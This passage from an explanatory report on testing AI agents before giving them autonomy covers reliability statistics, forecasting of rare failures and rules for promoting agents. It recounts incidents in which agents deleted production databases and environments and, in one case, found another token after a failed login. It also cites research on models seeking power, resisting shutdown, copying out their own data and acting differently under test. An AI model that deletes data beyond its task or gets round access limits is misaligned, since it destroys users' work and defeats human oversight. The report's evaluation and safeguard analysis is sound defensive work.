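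### When each failure can first show up

Some of these faults lie in the agent and others in the system around it. The table sorts eight kinds of failure by where the fault lies and gives the earliest stage at which a company can see each one.

| Failure | Where the fault mainly lies | Earliest stage that can show it | Why earlier or simpler tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent results | Agent | Sandbox, with repeated runs | A single run has only one outcome |
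| Misread policy | Agent, or gaps in the policy | Sandbox | Tests of the tools alone involve no decision |
| Tool faults | Both | Sandbox, with injected errors and wrong values | The tools in a normal test all work |
| Unusual users | Agent | Replay for single messages, approval stage for whole conversations | Simulated customers are too clear and polite |
| Wrong environment | Both | Sandbox with a stand-in for production | With only one database, the agent can't confuse two |
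| Excess permissions | System | Check of the live passwords and tokens, before the shadow run | Sandbox and replay use different ones |
| Slow drift | Both | Canary release that runs for weeks | Short tests end before customers, policies or the agent's notes change |
| Behaviour that changes under test | Agent | Replay, compared with the sandbox | Results from one setting can't show a difference |

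The earliest stage will not always catch the failure, because an unexpected tool fault or an unwritten exception to the returns policy may appear only in a shadow run or later. An agent that does worse in replay than in the sandbox has not necessarily recognised the sandbox as a test, because the real tickets may be harder.

A company can separate the agent's faults from the system's by imagining the incident with only one of them changed. If PocketOS had given the same agent a token that worked only in staging, the agent would have got an error message. A more careful agent would have asked Crane what to do, but the token and the backups would have remained a danger to the next agent, or to an employee who typed the wrong name. Both faults were therefore necessary for the deletion, and PocketOS had good reason to fix the system even if it never used that agent again.

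An interruption to Amazon's cloud services in December 2025 lasted 13 hours. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "user error", meaning badly set access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected only one service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions.

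Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out a bad decision by the agent. The access controls explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the controls. The Decoder points out that Amazon began requiring a second person to approve production access only after the incident.

### More testing or fewer permissions

Several people close to these incidents think the remedy was tighter permissions and better backups. Crane argues that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that limits have to be built into the access tokens and the systems that carry out commands. Madden calls such losses failures of tools rather than agents. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin warned after his experience with Replit that people should know exactly which data an agent can touch.

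The case for restrictions is strong partly because a restriction works whatever the reason for the agent's mistake. Restrictions can also save more money than more testing. In the shop's database example, Agent A makes a $50,000 mistake once in 1,000 tasks. If more testing helped the shop halve that rate, it would save $25,000 per 1,000 tasks. Backups that cut the cost of each mistake to $500 would save $49,500. They would cut the loss by 99% whatever the true rate is, so the shop wouldn't have to measure it first.

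But permissions can't block a wrong action while allowing a right one of the same type. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, and a $42 refund to the wrong customer is within every limit.

Agents also look for ways around restrictions. When its login failed, the agent at PocketOS found another token. Madden describes agents overriding warnings with the option that the warnings themselves name. In a case he cites, a request to add one field to a database ended with the loss of 87 tables. He admits that no database tool can stop an agent with the production password from connecting directly. The shop therefore has to test the agent on tasks that the restrictions block and see what it tries next.

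Backups need tests too. In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show The Challenge a few weeks before its premiere. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, said its investigation had found that the cause was human error, not AI. TV4 also said the backup system had failed, so Mastiff has to edit the season again from the raw footage. Whether a person or an agent deleted the files, trying to restore one old episode might have revealed the backup fault in time.

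A new safeguard can also cause confusion. In the Railway support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deleted volumes were still listed and described repeating the delete command. The volumes were in the new 48-hour waiting period. An agent could misread the list in the same way, so Railway's customers would do well to include the waiting period in their sandboxes.

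The argument for tighter permissions is stronger in the four incidents with the most detail. Yue wanted suggestions, which required only permission to read her emails. The agents at PocketOS and Replit needed access to test data, and comparing database structures didn't require permission to delete anything in production. Narrower access would have prevented each loss without any improvement in the agent.

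However, this result depends on the kind of incident, since all four were deletions, which permissions are good at stopping. The shop's most common problem is more likely to be refunds that the agent is allowed to pay but shouldn't, so the shop still needs to test the agent's decisions. The dispute is also narrower than it seems, because trying out a token or restoring a backup is itself a test before release.

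### What incidents cannot show

Incidents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. A company deciding whether to release an agent would treat these two rates very differently.

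The published cases are also unrepresentative. They tend to be failures that people notice within minutes and that make a good story, such as a deleted database. If an agent refunds 300 of a shop's customers slightly too much, the shop may never notice, and the error is unlikely to make the news. Failures that a test caught before release don't appear in the news either, so a collection of incidents can't show which tests work.

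Before April 2026, a token in an unrelated file was one of hundreds of things that could have gone wrong at PocketOS, and the company could not have built a sandbox test for each. Even a test for this failure might have missed it. If the agent used a stray token in one run out of 500, 100 test runs would have had only an 18% chance of catching it.

It is fairer to judge a company by the checks a careful one would have made without hindsight. A careful company would have tested restoring a backup, because disks fail and employees delete things by mistake whether or not the company uses agents. It would also have found out what a token could do before saving it in a file. It is much harder to expect a sandbox task with a broken login and a forgotten token from anyone who hadn't read about PocketOS.

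The shop can collect the missing numbers for its own agent by recording every run, including the uneventful ones, and every action that a permission blocked. If the payment tool rejected six refunds above the cap in 20,000 tickets, the shop would know that its agent attempts one about once every 3,300 tickets.

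## How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop's log also shows that none of those 20,000 tickets ended in a refund to the wrong person. The agent could still make this mistake as often as once in about 6,700 tickets, because an agent with that failure rate has a 5% chance of getting through 20,000 tickets without making it. The same calculation gives the upper limit on the failure rate for any number of clean runs, so the shop can use it to work out how long a trial has to last.

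### The bound for zero failures

If an agent fails on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop wants the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

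| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What failure rate do 100 clean runs still allow? | 1 − 0.05^(1/100) | Up to 2.95% |
| How many clean runs show a rate below 1 in 10,000? | ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 | 29,956 runs |
| How long does a canary with 200 tasks a day need for a 95% chance of meeting a 1-in-2,000 failure? | ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 = 5,990 tasks | About 30 days |

A hundred clean runs may look convincing, but an agent that makes 295 mistakes in 10,000 tickets could produce them.

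The 95% is the chance that the test rejects an agent whose failure rate is at the limit, not the chance that an agent that passed is below it. If the shop tried 20 versions that all fail on 3% of tickets, about one would get through 100 runs without a failure. A shop that keeps changing the prompt until a version passes can easily end up with such a version.

A clean result should therefore be reported with the failure rate it can rule out. For example, when Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they predicted no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which is the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations. Even a replay of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

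The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs has half the failure rate of the shop's limit of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit. The shop can plan a test that allows one failure, but it then needs about 47,400 runs to support the same claim.

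### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose the shop runs 100 test tickets 300 times each and gets 30,000 clean runs. Suppose also that one real ticket in 1,000 comes from someone returning a gift, and that the agent always refunds the wrong person on these tickets. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 test tickets is a gift return. All 30,000 runs would then be clean, even though the failure rate on real tickets is ten times the limit the shop thinks it has established.

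If a failure depends on the ticket, the sample size is 100 tickets, and the bound is 2.95%. Each repeated run counts as a full additional sample only if the failure can occur on any ticket at random. GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench were a mixture of the two kinds, and the shop won't know the mixture for a failure it has never seen. It should therefore use many different tickets to set a bound, and use repeated runs to measure consistency.

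Live tickets can depend on one another too. A wrong price list may cause 50 bad refunds in one afternoon and none in the following months. A 30-day canary can miss that afternoon even if it covers 6,000 tickets, because those tickets test only one month's worth of price lists.

The mix of tickets also changes after the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose a tenth of the shop's tickets are about damaged goods. A clean test of 29,956 tickets then includes about 3,000 of these, which shows only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. If a bad delivery raises their share to half, failures on damaged goods alone could bring the overall failure rate to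 1 in 2,000, five times the limit the shop thought it had shown.

The limit is higher if the grader misses some failures. If it catches a share *s* of them, the chance of a clean record over *n* runs at failure rate *p* is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, and the limit becomes about 3/(*sn*). If the grader catches half, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.9% after 100 clean runs. If the shop's employees catch 17% of wrong refunds, the same rate as the coding agent's testers early in their sessions, the shop would need about 176,000 clean approvals to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

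This correction works only if the grader has some chance of catching every kind of failure. If the grader never checks whose account received the money, no number of clean runs can show whether refunds went to the wrong person. False alarms cause a different problem. A grader that wrongly flags one run in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in 29,956 runs, and a person who has dismissed 29 of them may dismiss a real failure as well.

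Finally, if the shop updates the agent midway, the count strictly returns to zero. If the shop edits the prompt on day 20 of the 30-day canary, the new version handles only 2,000 tasks, and the chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 tasks drops from 95% to 63%. A shop that changes something every two weeks gets at most 2,800 tasks on each version, so it can't use the canary to show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 930.

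Even an update that only repairs a mistake is a reason to restart the count of clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse the new fault might be. They think confidence in a repair can come only from running the program for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

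Engineers faced these problems long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test flight-control software against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

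Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they studied, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

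Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because frequent bugs show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures of a command-and-control system, its testers had run it for 22 times its estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

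Redundancy is the other way to get around the problem. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the assumption of independence is weak. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

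Littlewood and Strigini argue that some inputs are hard for everyone, and this applies equally to an agent and a second model that checks its work. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1% of tickets and the checker misjudges 1%. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss a mistake on one ticket in 10,000. But if all the errors fall on the hardest 2% of tickets, where each model is wrong half the time, it would miss one on every 200. To find out which figure is right, the shop has to measure how often both fail on the same ticket, which again requires counting rare events.

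In one respect, agents are easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very high reliability for a slow system if each test runs much faster than real time. The shop's agent may get 200 tickets a day, while a sandbox could run thousands in an hour. It is harder to find 30,000 different, realistic tickets and grade the results correctly. Butler and Finelli also assume that the chance of failure stays constant over time, and note that testing takes even longer if it doesn't. An agent that accumulates notes for months may well break this assumption, and 30,000 short runs that each start with empty notes wouldn't reveal it.

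Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because people already do the job and also make mistakes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They then asked for more than a clean record:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
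| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required for deaths, but only two months for the 3.9 million required for injuries. Test driving can therefore measure injuries up to a point, but is impractical for measuring deaths. A fair comparison with human drivers would take even longer, because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, while the actual rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013 and many injuries go unreported.

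The shop's database agent would face similar delays. The employees make a severe mistake once in 20,000 records, so showing that Agent B does no worse takes 59,914 clean records, or about six months of work. Even if Agent B's true rate is 1 in 100,000, it has only a 55% chance of processing that many records without a severe mistake. Showing that an agent makes 20% fewer severe mistakes than the employees would take about 2.5 million records and 20 years, by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

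Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars released early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, though a crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and tests of particular scenarios, followed by pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. They expect some uncertainty to remain after these steps.

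### Prior evidence and design arguments

One reply to these calculations is that testers rarely start from nothing. Littlewood and Strigini make this precise with Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand with what the test shows. For an observer who starts with no view of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further period *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is

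*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a 30-day canary with no failures, this observer would estimate a 1-in-2 chance of no failures in the next 30 days and a 1-in-13 chance of none in the next 360 days.

A shop with good results from replay and a shadow run knows more than this observer, so it can reasonably be more optimistic. But its conclusion then depends heavily on its prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a system to have a median time to failure of a million hours and can test it for a thousand. A test without failures justifies concluding that the system meets this target only if they essentially believed it already.

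Such a belief needs evidence of its own, and past success provides little. If a team's previous *n* products all met a standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful agents, a company would still face a one-in-seven chance that the sixth falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

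Design arguments can add more, because they can show that a failure is impossible instead of merely rare. Suppose a review of the payment tool's code leaves the shop 90% sure that nothing can make it pay more than $100. The shop then tries 6,000 times to get a larger payment and fails. If a fault exists and had a chance *x* of staying hidden through those attempts, the probability of an excessive payment in the next 6,000 attempts is

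0.1*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

This never exceeds 2.6%, whatever the value of *x*. The observer with no prior view would put the same risk at 50%.

The gain depends entirely on the 90%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) addresses how to check such judgements. Caution is warranted, because expensive analyses that found accidents sufficiently improbable have been "so often wrong", according to *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025). Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness, because they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. For example, a proof about the payment tool doesn't help if the agent finds a password for the bank.

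Safety engineers use both kinds of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put a limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini expect good test results combined with a good development record to raise confidence only modestly.

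For the shop, a design argument works best for conventional code such as the payment tool. If the log records how often the agent attempts a forbidden action, and a separate check confirms that the tool blocks it, a very low failure rate becomes plausible without 300,000 clean runs.

### Oversampling dangerous conditions

The shop can also get more information from each run by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur. If it then gives each result less weight in proportion, it recovers the failure rate for normal traffic. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With *r*(*x*) as the share of real tickets that have condition *x*, and *t*(*x*) as their share of the test, the estimate is

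failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*xᵢ*) × *r*(*xᵢ*)/*t*(*xᵢ*),

where *f* is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it didn't. A condition that is 500 times as common in the test as in real work counts for 1/500 as much, so on average the extra failures cancel out.

Suppose the payment service times out before confirming a refund on one ticket in 1,000, and the agent sometimes responds by paying again. The shop runs 1,000 tests and causes a timeout in half of them:

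| | Tickets with a timeout | Other tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real tickets | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 500 runs | 25 | 0 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.005% | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about a fifth of that. Ordinary sampling would need around 500,000 runs to be as precise. If traffic changes, for example because timeouts become ten times as common during a sale, the shop can update the estimate by changing the weights, without running anything again.

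The estimate is weak because of the column of other tickets, where a single failure would add 0.2 percentage points and make the estimate about 41 times as high. Even 500 clean runs on these tickets allow a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which is 120 times the estimate. Oversampling therefore precisely measures the danger the shop thought of but provides very little information about the rest. If the test leaves out a condition, the formula counts its risk as zero.

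The weights also need to be right. The shop can count timeouts in its payment log, but it has no record of how often customers paste in a fraudulent email. The simulated timeouts must also resemble real ones, or the agent's 5% failure rate on them won't carry over to production.

The results of a deliberate search for the worst possible message can't be weighted to reflect real use, because the shop can't tell how often a real customer would send that message. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it tries the wrong messages.

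### Forecasting the worst cases from milder ones

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, propose a different way to learn about failures that a test hasn't yet produced. They measure each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it leads the model to behave in a given way. An agent that mishandles one ticket once in 20 attempts and another once in 10 million might pass both in a single run. The first ticket is a near miss, and the pattern of near misses may show how likely the agent is to mishandle the worst tickets in a much larger sample.

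The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *P* of each input in a test of, say, 1,000 inputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *P*), which rises with *P*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share *S* of inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
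4. Extend the line to the score that only one input in *n* exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one input in *n* exceeds, then *S* = 1/*n* at that point. Substituting this into the line gives

−ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, so *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))). The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before *b*, which contradicts its own previous line.

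Suppose the shop finds that the riskiest 1% of its test tickets have at least a 1% chance of a wrong refund, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 5% chance. For simplicity, the line below goes through these two points instead of ten:

| Tickets at least this risky | Score | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.10 | 5% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.67 | 14% (forecast) |
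| 1 in 100,000 | −0.24 | 28% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 44% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tickets adds 0.43 to the score. *a* is about −5.35 and *b* is about −12.78. With the printed sign, the formula would give 98% for the 1-in-1,000 tickets, but the shop measured 5%.

The straight line has some theoretical support. The highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel pattern applies and show that it often fits, but leave testing the fit in each case to later work.

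They tried the method on power-seeking, resisting shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, the same model answered multiple-choice questions, 41 of them about power. In one question, it chose between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies that reshape how the agency governs. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned answer.

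The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, which they call the log-normal method. The paper reports the three behaviours together:

| | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt | 5 percentage points | 12 points |
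| The same, when no test prompt had reached 50% | 14 points | 18 points |
| Forecasts that were too low | 24% | About 90% |
| Typical error for how many prompts exceed 50% | Factor of 11 | Factor of about 12,500 |

The straight line did better on all four measures, and it usually erred on the side of caution. But a quarter of its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes an agent look safer than it is. The average error also nearly tripled when the test had produced no clear example of the behaviour, which is when a company would most need a forecast. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into a single score for each prompt, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller average error in percentage points.

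An error by a factor of 11 matters for a release decision. If the method predicts that one prompt in 100,000 leads to misaligned answers, the true rate could easily be one in 9,000 or one in a million. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the typical error to a factor of about 3.4, but a company usually has only one test set. Since the line is based on ten inputs, a few unusual tickets could change its slope.

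The experiments also leave out most of what makes agents difficult. The model chose between two written answers and took no actions, and Jones and colleagues caution that such choices may not match its behaviour on open-ended requests. The test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when traffic changes. The largest forecasts covered 900 times as many prompts as the test, and a company might want to forecast much further.

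The number of runs required is another obstacle. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly from the model. An agent's refund comes at the end of many steps, so the shop would have to run every ticket repeatedly and count the failures. Running 1,000 tickets 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and a ticket with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure would still get through all 100 of its runs without failing 99% of the time. If fewer than ten tickets fail, there aren't enough points to fit the line.

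Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping inputs that are clearly not among the riskiest. The shop could run each ticket ten times, then use its remaining runs on tickets that failed at least once or came close, for example by looking up the wrong customer before correcting the mistake. They also propose continuing the measurements after release. The shop could rerun a sample of each week's live tickets in the sandbox. If the highest elicitation probability began to rise, the shop would have a warning before the first wrong refund.

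## Rules for ending probation

The shop needs more than a count of clean runs to decide when the refund agent may pay without approval, up to what amount, and what would make it lose that right. A manager with a long queue of approvals has a strong reason to give the agent more authority. Several groups have therefore proposed written rules that base an agent's authority on evidence.

### The Digital Apprentice

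Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out one of the most precise schemes. An agent has a separate level of authority for each skill, such as paying refunds or changing addresses:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe | Do the work |
| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Review every draft |
| L1 | Propose actions | Approve each action before it takes effect |
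| L2 | Act alone | Step in when there is an exception |

For the shop, L0 would resemble a shadow run, L1 is the approval stage, and L2 is a canary or full release. A person can move a skill from Pre-L0 to L0 after a set number of observed sessions. Later promotions also depend on the agent's record, which the system divides into windows of *N* consecutive outputs. The correction rate of a window *W* is

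ρ(*W*) = outputs in *W* that needed a human correction / all outputs in *W*.

A skill moves up a level after window *t* if it meets these conditions:

- **C1, improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, so ρ(*Wₜ*) < ρ(*Wₜ₋₃*).
- **C2, few remaining errors:** the correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- **Q1, quality:** at least a share *p* of the outputs reach a minimum quality score. This applies only if the company has a validated way to score them.
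- **Authorisation:** a person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records it.

Weber and Taneja give no values for *N*, *p* or the limits. Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 refunds, allows corrections on at most 5%, and wants 95% of refunds to score at least 0.8 out of 1. Its agent is at L1 and needed 12 corrections in window 1 and nine in window 2. This is how it does in windows 4 and 5:

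| Condition | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|
| C1: fewer corrections than three windows earlier | 6% against 12%: met | 4% against 9%: met |
| C2: corrections on at most 5% | 6%: not met | 4%: met |
| Q1: at least 95% score 0.8 or more | 96%: met | 97%: met |
| Authorisation | Not requested | Manager approves |
| Result | Stays at L1 | Moves to L2 |

The agent can now pay refunds on its own. The system demotes it automatically if its correction rate rises above another limit, or if requests become too different from those it has handled before. To return to L2, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

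The two windows differ by only two refunds, which could easily be due to chance. An agent that needs correcting on 6% of refunds in the long run would meet C2 in about 44% of windows. Because the shop checks after every window, such an agent has more than an 80% chance of meeting C2 at least once in three windows.

C1 requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that never needs a correction can never earn a promotion. An agent that steadily needs correcting on 1% of refunds would meet C1 only by chance, in about 35% of windows, while one that starts badly and becomes mediocre meets it easily. The shop could fix this by dropping C1 once the rate has stayed under the C2 limit for several windows.

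Careless reviewers also lower the correction rate, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors. But their promotion formula doesn't include the share that reviewers catch. The shop could add another condition, such as reviewers catching at least 80% of the planted errors during the window.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of a language model's written answers, which another language model scored. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers gave the system material on a professional's methods and style. No agent gained or lost authority in the pilot, so it did not test any of these rules.

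### What the thresholds establish

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes an earlier scheme that does specify numbers. It is for agents that help test and release software, for example by deciding whether to roll back a canary release. The last column below shows the range of true success rates compatible, at 95% confidence, with a result that just passes.

| Promotion | Requirement | Lowest passing result | Compatible true rates |
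|---|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26 of 30 | 70–95% |
| To acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with reviewers over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| To full authority, with a kill switch | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 89–98% |

An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of getting at least 26 of 30 decisions right, while one that is right 90% of the time has an 18% chance of getting fewer than 26 right. An agent would need at least 29 of 30 right to show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is above 85%. The requirement of no violations is also weaker than it seems, because an agent with 100 clean deployments could still have a true violation rate of almost 3%.

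This uncertainty is acceptable at the first promotion because a person still approves every action. It is harder to accept at the last promotion, which gives an agent full authority after as many as five failures in 100 deployments, regardless of how bad those failures were.

The shop can instead derive a threshold from its own costs. Suppose an approval takes an employee two minutes, or about $1 in wages, and employees catch half of the wrong refunds. If a wrong refund costs $42 on average and the agent makes mistakes at rate *e*, each approval saves *e* × 0.5 × $42. Approvals therefore cost more than they save when *e* is below about 4.8%. For a $500 television, the break-even rate is 0.4%, and the shop would need about 750 such refunds without a mistake to show that the agent is below it.

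### Proposals and tests

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and starts every new agent at a level called Probation. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes rules for teams of people and AI systems, with a separate level for each type of task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to evidence that still applies to its current situation.

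| Scheme | What has its own authority | What leads to demotion | What its designers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Each skill | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar requests | Quality of answers to 40–60 prompts |
| Baqar and colleagues | Each agent | No rule, only a kill switch | Eight weeks in a software pipeline, with partly simulated results |
| AWS | Each agent | Low score, low safety score or a detected attack | No results given |
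| Bara | Each type of task | One critical error, or two bad cycles in a row | An invented example |
| Shajari | Each permission and limit | Evidence that no longer applies | Software tests with a simulated broker |

None of these sources reports testing its promotion rules on a real deployment. Baqar and colleagues come closest, but they describe their results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", and the agent never reached full authority. People overrode the agent in 12.6% of decisions according to their table and 14.3% according to their text. These rates imply agreement of about 87% and 86%, both below the 90% that their own rule requires before an agent acts alone. The figures may include the early weeks, when the agent was less accurate, but the researchers don't report those weeks separately.

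Bara calls the thresholds in HAIF reasoned estimates that still need calibration, which also describes the numbers in the other schemes. A proper test would be to promote some agents by rule and others by a manager's judgement, then compare their losses over the following months.

### One level or many

A single level for the whole agent is easy to enforce and quick to measure, because every action counts towards it. But easy actions can hide failures on hard ones. If the agent's last 50 actions were 45 order lookups and five refunds, and its only errors were two wrong refunds, its success rate would be 96%, even though it got 40% of the refunds wrong.

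AWS's score has a similar weakness. Accuracy makes up 25% of it, and the rest comes from safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An agent with full marks on those four has 75 points. With an accuracy score of just 5 out of 100, it would pass the 76 points needed for the Trusted level, where it can execute and modify. Real agents are unlikely to score like this, but the example shows why a company should also set a separate minimum for accuracy. AWS already sets a minimum for safety that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

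Separate levels solve this problem but leave less evidence for each one. If one ticket in 1,000 is a gift return and the shop gets 200 tickets a day, filling a window of 100 gift returns would take 500 days. The shop would have to group gift returns with other unusual refunds or keep approving them by hand.

Separate permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to change addresses and send replacements can post a new television to a thief, even if it has a good record on both skills. Permissions can also combine this way when one agent passes work to another. AWS limits a delegated action to the lowest level held by any agent in the chain, so an agent can't get around its own limits by asking a more trusted one.

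Bara also has a person review every output before delivery if an error could do serious legal, financial or safety damage, however good the agent's record is. For the shop, this would mean that the agent could not delete orders alone, no matter how many $42 refunds it had issued correctly.

### Slow promotion and fast demotion

In Bara's scheme, an agent needs at least three good cycles for its first promotion, five for the next and eight for the last. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's example, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to reach the top level. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara argues that organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and more, so the rules should counter that tendency.

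The costs usually also favor longer testing. In the shop's database example, a month of full use by an agent with a hidden fault cost about 30 times as much as another month of testing. The case for longer testing is weaker when errors cost little, or when the agent replaces employees who make more mistakes than it does.

Fast demotion also causes false alarms. Suppose the shop demotes its agent when it gets more than 8 refunds wrong in a window of 100. An agent with a true error rate of 4% would exceed this limit by chance in about 2% of windows. At 200 refunds a day, the shop would demote a good agent about once a month. But if an agent's error rate jumped to 15%, the shop would catch it in the first full window 97% of the time.

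To stop an agent from being repeatedly promoted and demoted, AWS sets the score for promotion five points above the score for demotion. Bara requires two bad cycles in a row to demote an agent for an ordinary rise in errors. Neither precaution should apply to severe failures. Weber and Taneja's formula counts a large refund to the wrong person as one correction, the same as a misspelt name, so the shop would need a separate rule that demotes the agent after a single severe error.

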